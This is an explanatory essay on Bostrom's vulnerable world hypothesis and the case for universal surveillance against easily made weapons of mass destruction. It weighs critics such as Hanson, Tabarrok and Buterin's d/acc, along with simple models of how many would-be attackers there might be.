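# Do some dangerous technologies force ubiquitous surveillance? The argument and the decentralist reply

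## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that if people keep inventing, they will eventually discover a technology that ruins civilization, unless governments become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the idea its name and standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper drew attention mostly for the remedy he discusses, real-time surveillance of nearly everyone in every country. A rival programme from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, aims to make civilization harder to harm so that nobody needs to run such a system.

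### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

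In that history, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining his reasons, and explaining them spreads the secret. Suppose that he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The ban makes people wonder what the danger is. Some of the physicists who have lost their field work it out, and sooner or later one tells a friend or publishes in protest. Spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway. A ban on the ingredients would also fail. A government can stop glass production and seize batteries, but it cannot get rid of all metal, broken panes lie everywhere, and some people will have hidden supplies.

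Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. Governments would respond with paid informers, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb, but the knowledge of how to build one survives and is still available when people start making glass again.

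The world avoided easily made nuclear weapons because fissile material happened to be hard to make, not because of a treaty. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons are therefore expensive for reasons other than the energy they release, and nobody in 1933 could have known what those reasons would be.

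The worry is older than Bostrom's paper. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might enable small groups to cause mass destruction. The astronomer Martin Rees discussed similar dangers in his 2003 book, *Our Final Century*. Nielsen acknowledges that many others wrote about the worry earlier, but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

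### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. Nuclear weapons were grey because they are hard to build. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

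Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has "sufficiently" left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is lower than the urn image suggests. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, by the estimate Bostrom uses, cut world output by 15 per cent or less. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when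 the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. He thinks the occasional destruction of a whole region would already outweigh those objections for most people, including those who distrust government surveillance.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Well-run states try to prevent murder, and murders still happen.
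2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Because the hypothesis is conditional on all this, it does not imply that civilization is doomed. A world that changed enough in the right respects could survive drawing a black ball. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much change is enough, which depends on the ball. The definition also gives no date and no figure for "extremely likely", which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Nielsen points out that it covers every technology people might ever develop, far too many to explore, and that the only direct way to demonstrate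 it would be to invent something ruinous. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear even if the world stays as semi-anarchic as it is. He thinks most people hold the friendly view by default and have never argued for it.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could do this into four types, each with its own thought experiment.

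A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. The world would count as vulnerable if the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release.

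In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so. If missile submarines had been easy to track and destroy during the Cold War, neither superpower could have counted on retaliating, and each would have had reason to fire first.

In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each gain a little from a slightly harmful act, and the acts add up to devastation without the need for a powerful actor. This might have happened if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and ordinary driving and heating had been on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

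In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people cause a disaster by mistake. This type is called "surprising strangelets", after a speculative accident in a particle accelerator. A real miscalculation of this kind happened in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute to the explosion.

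Surveillance of individuals matters mainly for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Better domestic surveillance does not remove governments' incentive to strike, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with a firm grip on their populations. Polluters can usually be held to account after they emit, with little harm done if a few escape, and accidents involve no plot for surveillance to uncover. With "easy nukes", however, the attacker is one private person among billions. The threat of punishment does not deter him, and punishment after the attack comes too late. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, and if each of them destroyed a city, little would be left. The authorities would need preventive policing, which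 means finding these people while they are still preparing. Bostrom reaches this conclusion after setting aside a series of milder remedies, and illustrates it with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras that everyone would wear around the neck.

### What Bostrom concludes

He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen supports him with two examples. The first is Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis and who predicted, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. The second is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each under a thin skin of oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could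 start a blaze that fed on the sand and the air and spread across the surface. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet. Neither example shows how likely such a discovery is on Earth, but together they make it hard to take comfort from the fact that nobody has yet thought of one.

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. The weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its scope is also fairly narrow, since it supports the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors, but not closer policing in general. Bostrom does not judge whether the world should build such a system, all things considered. He lists dangers on the other side, including despots whom no rebellion could overthrow, majorities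 that impose their views on every part of life, and a world government that a pernicious ideology might capture permanently. Two years later, Bostrom and van der Merwe published *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version for general readers, which also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the arguments for such a system outweigh those against it.

Many readers have taken him to be recommending surveillance outright. He presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, some months before the journal version appeared, and Futurism reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary", with no "if" attached. The Oxford student newspaper ran a similar story, Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019), but its reporter also asked him about it. He replied that the paper "doesn't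 exactly argue for mass surveillance". It observes, he said, that two features of the world order leave civilization exposed to a black ball, and that a general capacity to cope with one would take extremely effective preventive policing, which mass surveillance would have to support, along with some way of settling the worst problems of global coordination. He conceded "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", and added that the world might be such that nothing else would save it. (Cherwell has him say this would be so "if we are lucky"; he presumably said "unlucky".)

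Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, gives a more hostile reading. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel named Bostrom among "the legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". The claim about stopping science is backwards. Bostrom thinks a general halt to research is hopelessly unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance and global governance appeal to him largely because together they would allow research to continue safely.

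Bostrom's defenders can also misstate his view, by making it too narrow. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Bostrom is "frequently misread" and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of a germ weapon able to kill billions in one use. Bostrom makes a broader claim in the policy summary at the start of his paper. He writes that to have a general capacity against inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone makes the invention. He also suggests that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for that protection. He leans towards recommending surveillance but stops short of it, and critics of the conditional claim are responding to a view he holds.

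### The decentralist reply

Buterin set out the opposing view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Roberts (2023) explained in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. Buterin agreed with much of the manifesto, including that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm. He disagreed with the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who want to speed up all technology, because he thinks its direction matters as well as its pace. His alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect, and among those to prefer the ones that do not concentrate power. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he explained the combination by dropping its parts one at a time. He argues that acceleration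 without the preference for defence makes attack easy, which leads to either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never steps down. Defence without decentralization leads towards central control, and he quotes the "freedom tag" passage as the extreme case. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and cites the pandemic, when government-funded research may have released the virus and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that it was airborne. He also rejects a general slowdown, because whoever cheats on it gets ahead.

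The two positions overlap. Bostrom recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones, and Nielsen notes the overlap with d/acc. Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes good and cheap enough. He doubts that this will always happen, because for some technologies an adequate defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or may never be found. In those cases, he thinks a head start for the defenders would only delay the danger.

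## How does the argument get from cheap weapons to surveillance and global governance?

Bostrom argues by elimination. He sets out the ways in which a civilization could survive a black ball, rejects most of them as inadequate and keeps what is left. He does not number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. If people keep inventing, they may discover a means of mass destruction that individuals can use and that needs only common materials.
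2. Among billions of people, some would use it whatever it cost them.
3. Civilization would then survive only if people had stopped inventing before that point, if nobody wanted to use the weapon, if some narrower measure such as secrecy kept it out of the wrong hands, or if somebody stopped every serious attempt.
4. People will not stop inventing, and nobody can change human motives enough.
5. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution would each fail against some possible weapons.
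6. A civilization that wants protection against whatever it may invent must therefore be able to stop attackers while they are still preparing, which means watching nearly everyone.
7. Every state would have to do this, and some dangers come from states themselves, so the same civilization also needs a way to make states cooperate.

Technical defences such as vaccines are not among the responses, because the argument is about what to do until a good enough defence exists, if one ever does.

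### Giving up technology

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so giving up technology would mean ending inventive work nearly everywhere. He is more open to giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy or a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but if the weapon remains easier to make than the defence once engineers have perfected both, this only delays the danger.

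In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok uses the uranium example to argue against bans. He argues that a ban on laser enrichment would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the technology for power stations, but would do much less to restrain North Korea or Iran. That is a fair point about bans, although if a ban kept GE from perfecting the method, North Korea could not copy it from GE.

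The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. He wants researchers to map the "tech tree", the network of inventions that depend on earlier ones, in advance so that governments could steer away from the dangerous branches. He argues that technology is easier to map than abstract science because engineers always work from existing techniques by explicable steps. Nuclear fission is a hard case for this proposal, because Rutherford, who knew the field as well as anyone, would have left the bomb off the map in 1933. A good map would also help people who want to cause harm, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself raise the risk by producing dangerous information.

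### Changing people's motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate rests on an assumption about how many attackers a future weapon would require. Since nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be, he uses a log-uniform prior, which treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. A weapon that lets one person kill a million people is roughly as probable as one that lets one person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody.

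Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at about 1.2 billion deaths. That takes 1,200 successful attackers if each kills a million people, 120 if each kills ten million, and twelve, two and one in the deadlier cases. Suppose that eight thousand people, or one in a million, are willing to attack. Halving their number leaves four thousand, which is more than enough in every case. Halving helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a gap of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in that gap is about one in ten. If the scale spans six, the chance is about one in twenty. Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent presumably comes from this calculation, though he does not show the working. On the same assumption, with a range from one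 attacker to eight thousand, persuading 99 of every 100 not to attack would remove only about half of the risk.

The result depends on the assumption. If we had reason to think that a particular weapon would require several thousand attackers, halving their number might be decisive. Bostrom also accepts that screening could help for a few years while a new technique still requires a specialist laboratory, because few people could use it and they would be known.

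Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed group, and suggests that totalitarian rule creates many of its members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance meant to catch such people could produce more of them. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković proposes the effect as a subject for research. Bostrom's logarithmic assumption also weakens the worry, because it implies that doubling the residual would hardly raise the risk. But that applies to a world without effective policing. If the police intercept nearly all plots and miss a fixed share, doubling the number of plotters doubles the number of successful attacks.

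### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Secrecy fails for the reasons the Szilard story illustrates, and it gets harder as more people share the secret. If each of 300 physicists has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. Attempts at secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that when scientists argued in public about whether to withhold some results on bird flu, the argument may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Sometimes a hint is enough to give the secret away. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design.

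Taylor's bomb still needed plutonium, which governments control. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials is an excellent answer to many threats, but it doesn't work if the ingredients are already in every home or if too many industries depend on them. Deterrence works on most people but, by definition, not on the apocalyptic residual. Caution at one laboratory does little good if a careless one later does the same work, and a risk assessment makes people safer only if someone acts on it.

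### The freedom tag

The remaining option is surveillance, backed by a force able to intervene. Bostrom illustrates it with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", developed from the ankle tags that some courts use in place of prison. It has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects, and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. An arrest follows only in the few cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings.

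People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. Encryption would not hide a plot, because the cameras would see the plotter's screen and keyboard. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of what else such a system could do. He also mentions weaker versions. In one, a random panel of 100 citizens sees an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten panel members think it worth investigating. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

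Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person a year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about 1.08 trillion dollars. World output that year was roughly 88 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, which makes the share about 1.2 per cent. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly 135 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom does not say which measure he has in mind. The adjusted figure suits the wages of local officers, but market rates suit cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. By 2025, with 8.2 billion people and output of some 117 trillion dollars, growth had brought the share at market rates down to about 1 per cent.

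The 140-dollar figure is itself an assumption, and he gives no breakdown. The world average also hides how much less poor countries can afford. In a country where income averages 700 dollars a person, the tags would cost a fifth of that income, so richer states would have to pay for them in poorer ones.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself, since many forms of crime would nearly disappear and governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. But most of that saving depends on officers using the tags against ordinary crime, which goes beyond the narrow purpose his argument supports.

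### Building it before the danger appears

Someone might accept all this and still prefer to wait until a real black ball comes into view. Bostrom thinks that could be too late. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week and that a blogger is now posting a way for anybody to turn the result into a weapon. The authorities might have days or hours to respond, and the Panopticon would take many years to build. International agreement can take even longer. Both superpowers spent the Cold War in fear of a nuclear exchange that they could have made much less likely by disarming, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. (He concedes in a note that governments did deal successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.)

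Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning about compulsory home cameras that officials could activate only with a warrant. Such a system might operate lawfully for many years and then pass to people who abused it out of panic or malice. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could run. He leaves open how much added risk of totalitarianism would be worth accepting, though the case for the standby system depends on it.

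Keeping the Panopticon on standby also has a practical difficulty, because a system that could be switched on overnight would probably have to be partly running already. If the warning comes a few hours before the attack, everyone must already own a tag, and the software must already be able to tell a weapon from a school chemistry project. Engineers cannot make it that reliable without running it on real people. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he proposes that the authorities should at first not use the system "to anything like" its full extent, which still permits some use.

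### Why one state's refusal matters

Suppose one country declines to take part in the surveillance, because its people value their freedom or its constitution protects their privacy. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, an attacker could avoid the surveillance by moving there. Bostrom writes that other states could not accept this, however admirably the country governed itself otherwise, and he compares the country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The argument is strongest for weapons that spread by themselves. An attacker with bombs would have to get each one across a border, so neighbouring states could partly protect themselves by searching whatever comes in, and the country that refused would bear much of the danger itself.

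Governments can also be the source of the danger, as when two rivals each have reason to strike first. Bostrom sees the same pattern in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Domestic surveillance doesn't change these incentives, so someone must be able to enforce agreements between states. For the "safe first strike" case, he suggests a global institution that orders all nuclear weapons dismantled and carries out inspections as intrusive as necessary, or one that keeps its own arsenal in case a state cheats.

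A dominant superpower could take the place of a world government. Bostrom writes that, for the hypothesis, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody else in an emergency. The argument does not require that superpower to act only by fully legitimate means. Bostrom is describing what would meet the requirement and does not say that he would welcome it. However, a state that distrusts a world body would presumably distrust a rival superpower more, and an attempt to become that dominant might provoke the kind of war that the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

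### General and partial protection

Bostrom's conclusion is about a general ability to cope with whatever people invent, so he rejects secrecy and control of materials, each of which would fail against some possible weapon. He accepts that they might still work against the weapon people actually discover, and says that anyone acting on the argument might sensibly begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, he suggests background checks on staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials and equipment, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

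The value of adding a freedom tag depends on what the partial measures miss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an easily used weapon of mass destruction this century, and that partial measures would contain four out of five such weapons. Universal surveillance would then address a remaining risk of 2 per cent, and reducing that risk would have to justify the burdens and dangers of surveillance. Bostrom, who ties the strength of the case to the probability that the hypothesis is true, could reply that a weapon which background checks can contain was never a black ball in his sense, because it would not devastate the world by default. That is correct, but the relevant probability is then 2 per cent. Someone who expects terrible inventions, but also expects modest precautions to contain most of them, has much less reason to want the Panopticon than the urn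 metaphor suggests.

Surveillance would not work in every case either. Bostrom claims only that it could stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 range with present technology, and more as the technology improves. Its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from legitimate activity. The freedom officers might fail to stop someone who could assemble a weapon from kitchen equipment in two minutes.

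### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of the paper. He doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft or computer hacking, although many people in the technology industry claimed there was one. He appended remarks by Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg. Kelly had argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. His index of the lethality of weapons through history rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

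This is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but less so against a sudden jump, because one discovery could break the trend. No one could have predicted fission from a chart drawn in 1933. A measure based on cost also leaves out theft, since thieves do not pay for development, as a commenter on Hanson's post observed about Soviet warheads. Still, without a trend, the reason to expect a black ball is that nature has surprised people before, which is hard to quantify.

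Hanson also objects to how little the paper says about the downsides of stronger governance. Bostrom explains that people already know them well, but Hanson answers that anyone who searches the far future for new benefits of governance should search equally hard for new harms. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he describes one such harm, a highly capable world government with the wrong goals. Bostrom can reasonably reply that he offers a single consideration for others to weigh, which may be sound although it is incomplete. But a reader who changed his mind because of that consideration alone would move too far towards control.

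Hanson suspects that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. Existing institutions also seem to him to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and he mentions the policy world's response to speculation about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving the quality of governance. Bostrom could reply that ignoring unlikely disasters is also a policy, and that governments that respond badly to alarms should prepare in advance. But those same governments would design and run the freedom tags.

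### Is there another way out?

An argument by elimination works only if it considers every alternative. Nielsen, who takes the hypothesis seriously, suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not say which is most promising. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok supposes that some white balls are antidotes to particular black ones. Cheap vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system could protect people from an engineered pathogen without surveillance. He concludes that people should invent widely and quickly. Drawing many balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive with or before the weapon, and a faster pace shortens any gap between them. If the weapon would have come in year 10 and the antidote in year 20, doubling the pace brings them in years 5 and 10, which cuts the period of exposure from ten years to five.

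One commenter on the essay replied that a Type-1 vulnerability devastates civilization by default, so anyone who assumes one has already assumed that masks will not save us. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. Both read too much into the definition, which describes a weapon relative to the defences that exist at the time. It implies that the masks now in warehouses would not be enough, but it does not rule out a stockpile built beforehand that prevents the vulnerability from arising.

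Another commenter made the more damaging objection that a defence must be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use the weapon only once, in one place, while the defence may have to work everywhere all the time. Faster research does not necessarily speed up manufacturing or vaccination campaigns. Tabarrok responds that something counts as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the weapon when both appear together, such as a vaccine at one dollar a dose against a virus that costs five dollars per infection. His conclusion follows if every weapon has such an antidote, but he and Bostrom disagree about whether every weapon does.

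Tabarrok's other main objection is that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may not use it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the "safe first strike" problem has a trivial solution, which is to forbid all states to use the weapon destructively. Tabarrok replies that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country still pays them because a small, organized group benefits. A commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that a solution can be trivial even if nobody adopts it, and that "effective" may mean well directed as well as powerful. Bostrom's sentence is true on that reading, but only because it assumes that the government will use its power well, which is what Tabarrok doubts. States might build the cameras, the monitoring stations and the world authority, and the people in charge might then use them for other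 purposes.

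## Which properties of a technology would make surveillance seem unavoidable?

Bostrom's easy bomb is hard to police in every respect. Most real technologies are hard to police in some respects and not in others, so whether one of them calls for watching everybody depends on the combination. Seven properties matter most:

1. The harm per incident determines how many attacks a society could survive.
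2. The number of people able to attack determines how many the authorities would have to watch. An employer can vet a few hundred specialists, but nobody can vet everyone who owns a computer.
3. If an attack needs a rare ingredient, governments can guard the ingredient and leave people alone.
4. Long and conspicuous preparation gives suppliers, neighbours and detectives time to notice. An evening's work behind a closed door gives them almost none.
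5. Preparation that resembles innocent activity forces the authorities to look closely at many innocent people, with all the false alarms that brings.
6. Harm that spreads by itself, as an infection does, saves the attacker from having to reach each victim, and borders do little to stop it.
7. If people can treat the victims or contain the damage after release, the police can afford some failures.

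A contagious disease is especially hard to defend against after its release. The physician John Sotos (2017) writes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that, unless most people were already vaccinated, somebody would have to notice the outbreak, identify the microbe, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and get them to people before the disease took hold. Leaders would also have to make the right decisions in time. Where such defences are ready beforehand, fewer attackers can do catastrophic harm, so there is less reason to watch people.

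Even Bostrom's freedom officers might miss an attack that takes only minutes, so universal surveillance is most useful against an intermediate kind of weapon. Neighbours and suppliers would not notice someone preparing such a weapon, but an observer who could watch the attacker's hands for several weeks would see that something was wrong.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how these properties combine:

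expected successes = N × p × q × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of people able to attack, p is the share of them willing to try, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody interferes, and r is the share of attempts that the authorities intercept. Common ingredients raise N, and preparation that is short, private or innocent-looking lowers r.

If 10 million people could use a technology and one in a million is willing to attack with it, ten people try. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is one. The chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, since an average of one allows for none or several. To reduce that risk to about 1 per cent, the authorities must intercept 99 per cent of attempts. With ten plots, that gives them about a 90 per cent chance of catching all ten. If one gets through, they must rely on the attacker failing.

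Now suppose all 8 billion people could use the technology. At the same rate of willingness, 8,000 people try, and 99 per cent interception still lets 80 through. If the weapon is so easy to use that every attempt succeeds unless intercepted, the police could miss no more than one plot in 800,000 to keep the risk at or below 1 per cent. Even if nine attempts in ten would fail without police intervention, they could miss no more than one in 80,000.

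Harm per incident does not appear in the formula, but it determines how many successful attacks are too many. If each of the 80 attackers killed a million people, the toll would be 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War but only a fifteenth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The police would have kept the harm below that threshold. If each attacker instead released a plague that could kill billions, a single success could cross it, and the same police force would not be enough.

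The period over which p is measured also matters. If p is the share of people who try each year, a 1 per cent risk is annual and compounds to about 63 per cent over a century.

Long preparation makes an attack less likely, because it gives the police more time to discover the plot and the attacker more chances to give up. Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. He bases this on past terrorist plots, most of them shootings and bombings, and on a survey of experts and forecasters. At that rate, of those who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Suppose that each month also carries a 20 per cent chance of discovery. A one-month plot would then go undiscovered 80 per cent of the time. For a year-long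 plot, 8 per cent of the attackers would persist and about 7 per cent of those would escape discovery, or roughly one in 180 of those who put in the first month.

The formula leaves out accidents. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) thinks far more people could destroy civilization by mistake than would want to. Surveillance that looks for malicious plans would miss a careless researcher who has none.

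### The least certain inputs

Sotos uses an even simpler model, whose two inputs are the number of people or groups that have everything they need to end civilization and the yearly chance that each of them does so. The median survival time of civilization, in years, is then about 0.7 divided by the product of the two. To approximate how many people might be able to misuse a future genetic technique, he counted those who wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found almost 180,000, although he accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms.

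In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos calculates how long civilization would last if 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends it. The median survival time is 3.8 years. But an attacker might need money as well as knowledge. If the project cost a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it. Even if each were as willing to attack as before, the danger would fall by a factor of 65, and the median survival time would rise to 251 years.

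Righetti makes a more detailed estimate based on people's education, money and practical ability. He puts the number who could engineer a virus at about 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, and AI assistance might raise the central figure to almost a million. He rates the evidence as good on how many people have the relevant degrees and savings, but poor on how many could succeed in a laboratory and how many would want to try. Experts disagree about the last two, and he suspects that security agencies hold private data on intent.

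His own guess is that about 0.3 in a million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. On these figures, the general public is less willing than specialists to use this weapon, whereas the example with 8 billion people applied one rate to everybody. At 0.01 in a million, only 80 people would try each year, and 99 per cent interception would let through fewer than one. A weapon much easier than a virus would presumably attract more people, but nobody knows how many more.

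Righetti's central estimate is a 0.15 per cent chance per year that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. At that rate it would take about 460 years for the chance to reach 50 per cent. The epidemic he has in mind would kill about 2.5 million people, far fewer than Bostrom's threshold. Sotos gets 3.8 years, largely because he assumes that willingness to attack is about twelve times as high. He also assumes twice as many capable people and counts only attacks that work, whereas Righetti expects four in five releases to fail. Neither Righetti nor Sotos has measured willingness. Sotos's figure of one in a million is an illustration, and Bostrom's is more or less one too, since he calls it plausible without citing any count.

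### Who has tried to kill on this scale?

Bostrom mentions two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had money and educated members, but Righetti recounts that it failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax and then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

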